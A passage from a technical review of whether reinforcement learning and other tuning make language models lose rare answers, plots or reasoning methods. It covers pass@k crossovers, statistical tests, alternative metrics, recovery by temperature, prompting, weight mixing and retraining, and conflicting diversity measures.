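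The researchers attribute the losses to the way reinforcement learning multiplies the probabilities a model already has. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning can't isolate that cause, because supervised fine-tuning also differs in training on worked solutions that the model didn't write. It does show that supervised fine-tuning on the same problems, from the same starting model, doesn't lead to the same losses.

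#### Perplexity on other models' solutions

Wu and colleagues also measured the starting and tuned models' perplexity on solutions written by two outside models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On AIME 2024 problems that only the starting model had solved, tuning raised perplexity from 1.24 to 1.39 for DeepSeek-R1's solutions and from 1.70 to 2.12 for Claude's. On problems from OlympiadBench, a larger competition set, that only the tuned model had solved, tuning lowered perplexity from 1.41 to 1.28 for DeepSeek-R1's solutions and from 1.65 to 1.38 for Claude's.

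These changes go in the expected direction. Small rises in perplexity compound over many tokens, so a rise from 1.24 to 1.39 makes a particular 1,000-token solution about 10⁵⁰ times less likely. But that figure applies to one exact string in another model's style, and a tuned model may reach the same answer with different wording. The largest rise, from 8.76 to 14.91, was on problems that neither model had solved, where tuning had no detectable answer to remove.

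### Could chance explain the losses?

Suppose tuning changed nothing, and both models have a 1/k chance of answering a problem correctly on each attempt. In k attempts, each model gets at least one correct answer about 63% of the time and none about 37% of the time. The chance that the base model succeeds and the tuned model fails is 0.63 × 0.37, or about 23%, and the chance of the reverse is the same. Some problems would therefore appear "lost" and others "gained" even though the models are identical.

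Only the imbalance between losses and gains is evidence of a change. If both models have the same probability of solving a problem and only one solves it, it is equally likely to be either model. The number of losses should then behave like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses, which is the comparison made in McNemar's test. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, the test calculates the probability that 223 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 175 to 48. The table gives this probability for all the tuned models in Wu and colleagues' main comparison, counting imbalances in either direction.

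| Tuned model | Share retained | Lost | Gained | Probability of such an imbalance by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 94% | 163 | 36 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 93% | 175 | 48 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| OLMo-2-1B | 88% | 104 | 83 | 0.14 |
| AceReason-7B | 98% | 56 | 28 | 0.003 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 97% | 86 | 26 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| OVR-7B (images and text) | 99% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| AceReason-14B | 99% | 23 | 8 | 0.01 |
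| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 99% | 23 | 16 | 0.34 |

Chance can't explain the imbalance for either version of ProRL or for Skywork, and it is unlikely to explain it for AceReason-7B. The evidence for AceReason-14B is weaker, especially since the table includes tests of eight models. The results for the other three models are compatible with no net change.

The share retained can mislead. OLMo has the lowest share in the table, but it gained nearly as many problems as it lost. Wu and colleagues drew only 256 samples per problem for this model. Many of its correct answers may therefore have been close to the limit of detection before and after tuning.

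AceReason-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B started from the same model, but on OlympiadBench Skywork lost 31 problems and gained none, while AceReason lost six and gained four. Applying RLVR to this starting model therefore does not always cause heavy losses on that set.

None of the small comparisons is statistically significant on its own under the test. An imbalance at least as large as three to nothing, the result on AIME 2024 for ProRL-1.5B-v1, would happen by chance 25% of the time. For Yue and colleagues' lists of solved problems, the figures are 12.5% for four to nothing and 37.5% for four to one. These results are in the same direction as the large study's but add little evidence.

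Losses that accumulate during training are more convincing. Wu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with DAPO and tested it every 30 steps, with 256 samples per problem. On OlympiadBench, the model had lost 22 problems and gained 13 by step 30, a difference that chance could easily explain. By step 300 it had lost 61 and gained 5, an imbalance that would arise by chance with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

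Even when losses far outnumber gains, that doesn't show that the lost answers have a probability near zero. Suppose an answer's probability falls from 3/k to 0.5/k. With k samples from each model, it counts as lost 58% of the time and as gained 2% of the time, so a sixfold drop in probability can produce almost 30 times as many losses as gains. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, the test shows that probabilities near the threshold fell more often than they rose. The net loss was 127 problems, or about 4% of those tested, but the counts don't show which of the 175 lost problems the tuned model would miss again if resampled.

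The test also covers only one pair of models. Training with a different random seed could have lost different problems, or fewer.

### Lucky guesses

With thousands of attempts, a model can find a short answer without being able to solve the problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random 8,192 times would have a more than 99.9% chance of hitting the right answer to a given problem at least once. Models don't guess this evenly, but a starting model's score of 93.3% at this budget isn't proof that it can work out 28 of the 30 answers.

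*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. In one set of probability questions, the correct answers took only 30 different values, and the starting model solved every question within 8,192 attempts. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a proportion τ of its attempts.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

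pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1 the weights are equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k increases, the weight shifts towards τ = 0. At k = 1,024, half of it is on values below 0.0007, so pass@1,024 depends mostly on whether the model ever succeeds and hardly at all on how reliably.

Dragoi and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, and tested it on mathematics problems unlike those in its training data. The starting model solved 14.9% of them on at least a fifth of attempts and 1.1% on at least four-fifths. After GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. On the unfamiliar probability questions, the starting model solved more problems than the tuned one when τ, the required share of correct attempts, was below 0.01, but its score had fallen sharply by the time τ reached 0.025.

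Cover@τ makes the threshold explicit. If each problem has one correct answer, it is the share of problems for which the model gives that answer with probability at least τ, so Wu and colleagues' counts for mathematics concern Cover@τ with τ at about 0.000366. A higher τ excludes lucky guesses, but it also excludes valid solutions that the model rarely finds. Because Cover@τ doesn't separate the two, a study of rare modes can't discard every answer with a probability below 20%.

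Coding problems are a better check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found crossovers on these problems too. On the three coding sets that Wu and colleagues used, ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost 37 problems and gained 16, an imbalance that chance would produce about 0.5% of the time. Guessing therefore can't account for all the losses.

Yue and colleagues also tried to remove guessable problems from AIME 2024. They asked the base model to answer without reasoning and dropped every problem it got right at least once but less than about 5% of the time. The curves for the remaining 18 problems showed a similar pattern.

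### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also write out a long solution, make mistakes and still arrive at the correct number. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this inflates pass@k for base models. Their alternative, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of thought, the written reasoning, are correct. The estimator has the same form:

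CoT-pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where d is the number of attempts that pass both checks.

A separate language model with 8 billion parameters checked the reasoning. It judged each solution several times, and the researchers reported results under three rules, which required at least one, a majority or all of the judgements to be favourable. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, a version of it tuned by reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

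The base model caught up with or overtook the tuned one on ordinary pass@k, but the tuned model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 problems are especially useful because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the tuning data had integer answers.

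Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only correct final answers can improve the reasoning behind them. If valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does, valid attempts receive a higher reward on average, so GRPO tends to make them more likely. The argument fails on problems where a faulty shortcut gives the right answer just as reliably.

The result depends on the judge's accuracy, and large sampling budgets magnify the effect of its errors. A judge that wrongly accepts one flawed solution in a hundred has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 flawed solutions. Such false acceptances should mostly help the base model, which produces more flawed solutions with correct answers, so they can't explain the tuned model's lead. A judge that rejects valid but untidy solutions would hurt the base model. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest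 cases by hand but didn't have the resources to check them all.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some solutions themselves. They checked school mathematics problems that a model had solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the tuned model for 23 of its 25. On the hardest AIME problems that each had solved, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the tuned model for four of six. These samples are small and come from less capable models than those Wen and colleagues tested, but they show that many of the base models' rare successes involve valid solutions.

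CoT-pass@k in effect counts an answer as a mode only if valid reasoning supports it. A tuned model can gain modes under this definition while losing them when every answer counts, because the answers it dropped may be ones it used to reach only by accident.

### Longer training and tool use

ProRL argues that earlier studies stopped training too soon and covered too few subjects, and that prolonged reinforcement learning on varied tasks expands what a model can solve. It used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model so that the tuned model could keep moving away from its starting point. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL reported new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged a fall in pass@k.

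Wu and colleagues' counts limit this claim without refuting it. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 problems, more than any other model they sampled as heavily, and some of those gains are probably real. But it lost more than three times as many. Wu and colleagues also say their Reasoning Gym results differ from ProRL's published ones because they treated the starting model's answer format more leniently. Four of the eight people who wrote the ProRL paper also worked on this study, so it wasn't the work of hostile critics.

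*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar mix of gains and losses. During training, some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. The gains need a control, because the base model would also solve some of those problems if given another 256 attempts.

The results also depend on the task. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining usually covers standard mathematics and coding problems heavily, which may explain why the studies that use them find so few gains.

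#### Agents that can search

A model that uses tools can fail for reasons that don't arise in a single written answer. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent may need to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, repeating the attempt won't provide the second search it needs.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) introduced PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small collection of paragraphs, then tested it on 100 questions of each of three kinds, with 64 attempts per question.

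On questions where one search had to build on another, the starting model scored 0.363 on a single attempt, slightly ahead of the tuned agent's 0.335. The tuned agent overtook it at around four attempts, and its lead grew to 0.81 against 0.77 at 64 attempts, which is the reverse of the usual crossover. On mathematics problems without tools, each model solved three problems that the other didn't.

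The lead of 0.81 to 0.77 comes from five questions gained and one lost. An imbalance this large would arise by chance 22% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a real advantage. However, Zhai and colleagues drew separate samples for other limits on the number of searches, and at 64 attempts the tuned agent also led by four, four and two questions with one, two and three rounds respectively. That makes a real advantage on these 100 questions more likely. An earlier checkpoint of the same training run scored 0.78, which suggests the size of the advantage isn't very stable.

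Zhai and colleagues say the starting model can't solve the gained questions with any number of attempts. Sixty-four failures can't establish this, because they are consistent with a success probability of up to about 4.6% per attempt. The researchers' own analysis suggests reweighting. In all five gained questions, the starting model had found the right intermediate fact but failed to use it correctly in the next step, and it assigned high probability to most of the tuned agent's search queries.

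They also trained a version by supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same 200 questions. It lost seven of the two-step questions and gained three, whereas Wu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning gained more than it lost. The seven-to-three split could easily be chance. But the version trained with GRPO solved nine questions that the supervised version didn't, and the supervised version solved only one that the GRPO version didn't. A split that uneven would arise by chance only 2% of the time. So neither kind of tuning reliably preserves more answers, and the result may depend on the task and on the quality and variety of the examples.

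### One correct answer can hide lost methods

All these counts show only whether a model reached a correct result, not how. Suppose a base model solves a counting problem with a formula on 5% of attempts, by recursion on 3% and by listing every case on 2%. After tuning, it solves the problem with the formula on 80% of attempts and with each of the other methods once in ten million. Its pass@k rises at every k, and Wu and colleagues' method would record the problem as kept. If each method counts as a mode, the tuned model has effectively lost two of its three modes.

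If no correct answer to a problem appears in 8,192 attempts, every method that leads to one has probably become too rare to detect. But a problem counts as kept if even one method remains, so the retention rates of 93% to 99% for the models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters don't measure how many methods survived on the problems those models kept.

Sorting the correct solutions in the existing samples by method would help fill this gap. In the example, 8,192 attempts by the base model would contain about 160 solutions that list every case, while as many attempts by the tuned model would probably contain none.

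## Whether missing modes can be brought back

When a plot or a method has stopped appearing in a tuned model's samples, an experimenter can change the model or its settings and see whether it returns. If a small change is enough, the model must still contain most of what it needs to produce the mode, and tuning had only shifted the mode's probability to other outputs. The mode may still count as lost under the original prompt, where its probability can be far below the threshold. A recovery test measures how easily someone can undo that loss.

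Failing to bring a mode back is weaker evidence than succeeding, because a stronger attempt might have worked. But stronger attempts are harder to interpret when they succeed, because they add more information from outside the model. Raising the temperature adds none. A new prompt adds a few words, mixing in the weights of an earlier version adds whatever that version could do, and further training can teach the model a mode it never had.

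### Raising the temperature

At temperature T, a sampler raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose again that a single token decides Model A's plot. At T = 2 the sampler takes the square root of each probability, so the dominant plot is 17 times as likely as each rare one instead of 291 times. Its probability falls from 0.97 to 0.65, and each rare plot's rises from 0.0033 to 0.038. A hundred stories would then contain nearly all ten plots.

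In a realistic version of Model B, the five lost plots might each have a probability of 10⁻¹² instead of zero. At T = 2, this rises to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is still about 800 times smaller than the threshold of 0.000366. Under these ideal conditions, raising the temperature distinguishes the two models.

But the calculation leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose 50,000 nonsensical tokens also have a probability of one in a billion each, and that the total probability of nonsense is the same at every position in a 200-token story.

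| Temperature | Dominant plot | Each rare plot | All nonsense tokens together | Stories free of nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.0033 | 0.00005 | 99% |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.0082 | 0.0015 | 74% |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.018 | 0.041 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.019 | 0.51 | practically none |

Raising the sampling temperature above 1.5 barely increases the probability of the rare plots, because most of the probability lost by the dominant plot goes to nonsense. The stories become unreadable well before that point.

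Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, prove a general version of this. They measure recall, the share of a reference distribution of good text that the model covers. Text counts as fully covered if the model gives it at least λ times its reference probability, so λ acts as a threshold. For texts of L tokens at temperature t,

recall ≤ (share of all possible strings that are acceptable) × e^(ZL/t) / λ

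where Z is the largest gap between any two of the model's token scores. As t rises, the exponential falls towards 1. The upper limit then approaches the share of acceptable strings divided by λ, which is close to zero because almost all strings of tokens are gibberish. For programming problems, they estimated that the tokens making up 90% of the next-token probability were only 0.03% of the vocabulary.

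In one experiment, a model was trained to write multiplications of two-digit numbers, with some leading digits made rare in the training data so that the rare modes were known. Raising the temperature increased recall at first, but recall then fell towards zero. On programming problems and stories, recall rose little or not at all before falling. Raising the temperature can therefore bring back modes that are merely rare, but with ordinary text the output may become nonsense first.

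Other tests on open-ended text show similarly small gains. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23. At a temperature of 2, the text was often too garbled to categorise. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a version of Llama-3.1-8B not trained for diversity was less diverse at a temperature of 1.2 than a diversity-trained version was at 0.8.

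D K and Hatzel (2026) conclude in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* that temperature does little to increase the variety of plots. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, with two human stories for each, and had ten tuned models write two stories per prompt. Judges saw a reference story and two others, and chose which of the two had a narrative more like the reference's. When one of the two came from the same source as the reference, the judges usually chose it 80% to 90% of the time if the source was a model, and 31% of the time if it was a human.

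The temperature test used three checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of tuning. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 lowered self-similarity from 99% to 77% after supervised fine-tuning and barely changed it after preference tuning. The test didn't go above 1, the temperature at which the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures artificially narrow the model's distribution, and the test shows that undoing this narrowing didn't help much. It leaves open what a higher temperature would have recovered. The test also left out the base model because it didn't write coherent stories.

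Sometimes the gap between options' scores is too large for any practical temperature to restore the right proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. On some such tasks, the top option's score was more than 14 above the next, which makes the second option about a million times less likely. They calculate that restoring a 70/30 split from such a gap would take a temperature of about 17, while the service's limit is 2. At a temperature of 2, the second option would still have a probability of about 0.0009, which is above the threshold of 0.000366, so an experimenter could detect that the option still exists but could not restore the right proportions.

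Another approach avoids nonsense without adding anything to the model. An experimenter can estimate how often the model gives each final answer, then try the most common answers once each instead of drawing at random. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect for a small Qwen model after long supervised fine-tuning in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. Eight ordinary draws included the right answer for 74% of questions, while the eight most common answers included it for 88%. So on many questions the fine-tuned model still gave the right answer fairly often, but it gave a wrong one much more often.

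### Changing the prompt

A few words in the style of a tuned model can narrow a base model's output, so a different prompt might widen a tuned model's output. The chat format is one thing to vary. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the role markers and other special tokens in chat templates make a model's answers more alike, even at high temperatures.

The best-known method is verbalized sampling (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke.

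Zhang and colleagues have a theory of why this should work. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct, and found that the raters tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful. If the reward therefore includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of the base probability, the optimum from the theory of reward optimisation becomes

p(y) ∝ a(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true reward/β)

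When α equals β, the exponent is 2, so an answer that was ten times rarer than another equally good one becomes a hundred times rarer. No mode's probability falls to zero, and in principle, applying a temperature of 1 + α/β to whole answers would exactly undo the sharpening. But samplers apply temperature to one token at a time, which isn't equivalent.

Verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, measured by the average distance between embeddings. Zhang and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a poem task at successive stages of tuning. The base model scored 45.4% for diversity. After preference tuning, direct requests scored 10.8% and verbalized sampling about 30%, or two-thirds of the base model's score. Models asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed the states with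 probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each name appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

#### A list is not a set of draws

The main objection is that several answers in one output have a different distribution from several separate outputs, because a model writing a list avoids repeating itself. If Model A writes its dominant plot first and then rules it out, the probability of each of the nine rare plots rises from 0.33% to 11%. A list of five then always contains five different plots, while five separate stories from the same model contain 1.15 on average.

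This also makes the diversity scores hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues usually collected 30 answers per prompt, in six lists of five. Suppose a model wrote the same five poems in every list, and these differed from each other as much as the base model's poems do on average. Of the 435 pairs, 75 would be identical, and the score would be 37.6%, higher than verbalized sampling achieved. A model could therefore score 30% after recovering only a handful of poems. Counting distinct answers is more informative. On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, verbalized sampling found more of the correct answers than the other prompts did.

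In verbalized sampling, asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a plain request for all the answers performed about as well as one that also asked for probabilities. With up to 100 answers per question, Llama 8B covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities, while GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' own study, human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for direct requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. For poems and stories, however, most of the gain came from the probabilities.

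Jang and colleagues found that lists can match a target distribution much more closely than draws do. They measured the total variation distance from the target, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Across five tasks whose prompts stated the target, eight ways of asking for a single draw each had an average distance of at least 0.43, compared with 0.03 when the model was asked for a list or a table of probabilities. However, the model could largely copy the target from the prompt. On 100 opinion survey questions, where the prompt didn't give the true distribution, the distance was 0.22 for a direct description and 0.46 for repeated draws. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) cites several other studies with the same pattern.

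A list can show that the model can still produce a mode, provided the prompt doesn't name that mode. It doesn't show how probable the mode is under the original request. The same is true of the physicists that Llama 4 named once the prompt had ruled out Stephen Hawking.

Varying the wording between calls avoids the problem of lists. Jang and colleagues reordered the survey options, rephrased the questions and moved the description of the imagined respondent. These changes raised the average entropy of repeated answers by 0.417, whereas changing only spacing, punctuation and an opening phrase raised it by 0.003. Each version of the prompt may still produce nearly the same answer every time, so the added variety may come from switching between several narrow distributions.

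Asking for something different is less effective. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the stories that the models in its group had already written and asked for one as different as possible. The models' stories remained much closer to one another than to the human stories from Reddit. This comparison can't show whether particular plots came back, because ten new plots could still resemble one another more than they resemble any of the human stories. The automatic judge in this test also agreed with human judges only 77% of the time.

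### Mixing in earlier weights

Two versions of the same model can be combined by averaging their corresponding weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Dang and colleagues did this with models they had fine-tuned for ten passes through a set of worked mathematics solutions. As fine-tuning went on, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

They attribute the fall to uneven success rates across problems, which also let pass@k curves cross. Long fine-tuning pushed success rates on individual problems towards 0 or 1, and repeated attempts help little when the model almost never solves a problem.

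Averaging each late checkpoint equally with the checkpoint from the end of the first pass restored pass@k almost completely and also raised pass@1. A higher temperature raised pass@k less and made the average attempt less accurate.

The early checkpoint could already solve the problems in question, so the return of those answers after mixing in its weights doesn't by itself show that the late checkpoint still had them. Better evidence is that some mixtures beat the late checkpoint on pass@1 and also beat the early one on pass@k, so the early weights don't account for the whole result. A stricter test would reduce the early checkpoint's share until the answers disappear again. If answers still return at a share of 5%, the late checkpoint was probably already close to producing them. The study's main results also stop at 32 attempts, so they concern answers with probabilities of a few percent,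 not very rare ones.

Jang and colleagues varied the size of the tuning update in a similar way. They took the difference in weights between a tuned Qwen model and its base model, multiplied it by factors from 0 to 1.25, and added the result to the base weights. The average probability of the top answer was 0.59 at a factor of 0 and 0.95 at 1.25.

### Retraining

Reinforcement learning can restore a right answer that wrong answers have crowded out, but it won't restore one that another right answer has crowded out. With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps the original probability ratios among equally rewarded answers. Dang and colleagues prove for a simple case that training without the penalty ends with a single good answer.

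Factual questions usually have one right answer, which makes them a good test. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without reasoning first. The reward was 1 if a larger model judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise. They removed every test question about the same fact as a training question. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

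| Model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 46.4% | 29.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% | 36.9% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 34.1% | 23.7% |

Before training, the model had also generated 128 answers to each test question. Of the questions it got wrong when always choosing the most likely token, reinforcement learning corrected about half of those with 9 to 16 right answers among the 128, and 6% to 13% of those with none.

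The rewards concerned other facts, so the model can hardly have learned the answers to the test questions from them. Even supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers to the training questions improved test accuracy by less than three percentage points. Recovery is therefore a much better explanation than new knowledge.

The pass@k curves support this. The trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts increased, and by 256 attempts the original models could usually produce the same facts.

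It is less clear how deeply the facts were hidden. By the rule of three, no right answers in 128 samples means a probability below about 0.023. An answer with a probability of 0.005, well above the threshold of 0.000366, would still be missing from 128 samples more than half the time. Judging errors may also have contributed to the apparent repair. In a check of 200 answers, the judge accepted none of the 80 that people considered wrong, which still allows a false acceptance rate of up to 3.7%. It also rejected 20% of the right answers from before training but only 8% of those from after, so some "repaired" answers may only have become easier for the judge to recognise.

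All three models were already instruction-tuned, and the study didn't test their base versions. It shows that further training can make rarely expressed facts easy to retrieve, but not that instruction tuning had hidden them.

#### Recovered or newly learned?

The evidence from the training questions is more ambiguous. For about 18% of these questions, no right answer had appeared in 128 samples. Training on such questions alone produced 83% of the full improvement on the test questions, more than training on an equal number of easier questions did. Yang, Zang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model already contained the knowledge but rarely expressed it, and that training reinforced the right answers when they were sampled.

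On the training questions, a lucky guess would look the same. The model answered each question 40 times, five times in each of eight passes. If it guessed a year at random from a hundred plausible ones, it would have a 33% chance of being right at least once. The reward would then strengthen an answer the model had never known.

Two controls would help separate recovery from learning. The simpler one is to sample the tuned model again before any retraining, because an answer with a probability of 0.5% has a 47% chance of appearing in a second set of 128 samples even without retraining. The experimenter can also score the missing answer with the base model and with the tuned model before retraining. Recovery is plausible if the base model gave the answer a substantial probability and the tuned model gave it a small one. If both probabilities are negligible, the model may have learned the answer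 from the retraining.

Withholding some suppressed modes from the retraining data works as a test for open-ended text as well as for facts. Suppose tuning has suppressed nine of ten plots. An experimenter could retrain the model on stories with four of the nine and check whether the other five return. A second copy, trained for as long on stories with only the dominant plot, would show whether any further training brings those five back.

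The strictest control is a model that never had the mode, for example because its developers removed every story with that plot from the pretraining data. Both models then receive the same retraining. If the tuned model writes the plot after ten examples and the control needs a thousand, the tuned model already had most of what it needed to write it. If both need about the same number, the plot's return is not evidence that it survived tuning.

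## Why one measure reports collapse and another does not

Whether tuning seems to have narrowed a model can depend on the diversity measure used. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) applied four measures to the same outputs and got conflicting results. They compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage of tuning. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from each version, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, on 15 tasks, most with 500 prompts.

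### Four measures of the same answers

Two of the measures, mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score, use sentence embeddings. N-gram diversity depends only on wording. It is roughly the share of the 16 answers' short token sequences that aren't repeats, corrected for length. The contradiction score comes from a classifier that compares two answers sentence by sentence. It is near 0 when the answers entail each other, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when they contradict each other.

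The table compares the base model with Think, a tuned version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The scores exclude this reasoning.

| Task | Version | N-gram diversity | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 6.9 | 1.16 |
| Stories | Think | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 1.12 |
| Contested topics | Base | 0.24 | 0.41 | 4.6 | 1.09 |
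| Contested topics | Think | 0.74 | 0.09 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| School mathematics | Base | 0.45 | 0.17 | 2.1 | 1.08 |
| School mathematics | Think | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.70 |

On stories, n-gram diversity more than tripled while embedding distance fell by 63%. A researcher who measured only n-gram diversity would report that tuning had made the stories more varied. Averaged over all 15 tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. For Think, n-gram diversity rose on ten tasks but fell on the other five, four of which were mathematics or coding.

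The two kinds of measure disagree because they use different units. N-gram diversity measures wording, so a model can score high by telling one plot in many different words. It also counts repetition within answers, not just between them, so a base model that gets stuck in a loop halfway through each story would score low even if every story were about something different. This may explain part of the 0.23.

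The contradiction score hardly changed on stories, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models still write logically distinct narratives. That reading is generous, because the classifier compares two stories' first sentences, then their second sentences, and so on. Two versions of the same plot can score close to 1 just because they mention different details in a different order.

On contested topics, Think's score stayed slightly above 1, while the score for Instruct, a tuned version that answers directly, fell to 0.95. The researchers say they can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect incoherence or a range of opinions.

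### When the narrowing happened

Think and Instruct went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. A third group of six models, RL-Zero, went through only reinforcement learning. The next table shows how much of the base model's embedding distance each stage removed or restored, in percentage points averaged over the 15 tasks.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Share left at the end |
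|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the difference between Think and Instruct to the training data. Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a broader mix of sources.

Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the distance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The figure of −38 is the loss that remained after further training on broader data, which recovered about 40% of the lost distance on the median task. An embedding score can't show whether the recovered variety had survived in the weights or came from the new examples.

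Much of the diversity behind RL-Zero's 93% may have survived because tuning changed these models less than it changed Think. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on a single attempt, close to the base model's 56% and far below Think's 93%.

#### Suppressing the reasoning

The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering restricted Think's answers. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer directly, and concluded that this recovered no diversity on any task.

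Their scores support this on 12 of the 15 tasks, where embedding distance changed by less than 0.06 in either direction. The distance rose considerably on the three summarisation tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But quality fell too, as a language model judge had preferred Think's summary to the reference 38% of the time, and this dropped to 12.5%. Some of the added variety may therefore be variation among poor summaries.

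### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Measured diversity can fall because a model gets better. Karouzos and colleagues credit this argument to Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), who hold that much of the apparent loss comes from tuning removing the many wrong or irrelevant answers that base models produce. Shypula and colleagues (2025) measured diversity only among outputs of sufficient quality and found that preference-tuned models kept more of it.

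A tuned model can offer more useful variety even after losing modes. Suppose the base model writes ten plots equally often, but only 10% of its stories are readable. The tuned model writes only five plots, but all its stories are readable. On average, 16 samples from the base model contain about 1.5 different plots in readable form, while 16 from the tuned model contain about 4.9. With 1,000 samples the order reverses, because the base model shows all ten plots and the tuned model only five. Filtering by quality is the right choice for estimating what a user will get from a few attempts, but it doesn't show that tuning preserved every good answer.

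Karouzos and colleagues tested the argument on six tasks with checkable answers. They calculated the embedding distance among all outputs and among correct outputs only. If tuning had only removed errors, the distance among correct outputs would not have changed. The last column below is the fall in distance among correct outputs divided by the fall among all outputs.

| Task | All outputs, base to Instruct | Correct outputs, base to Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
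|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP (coding) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |

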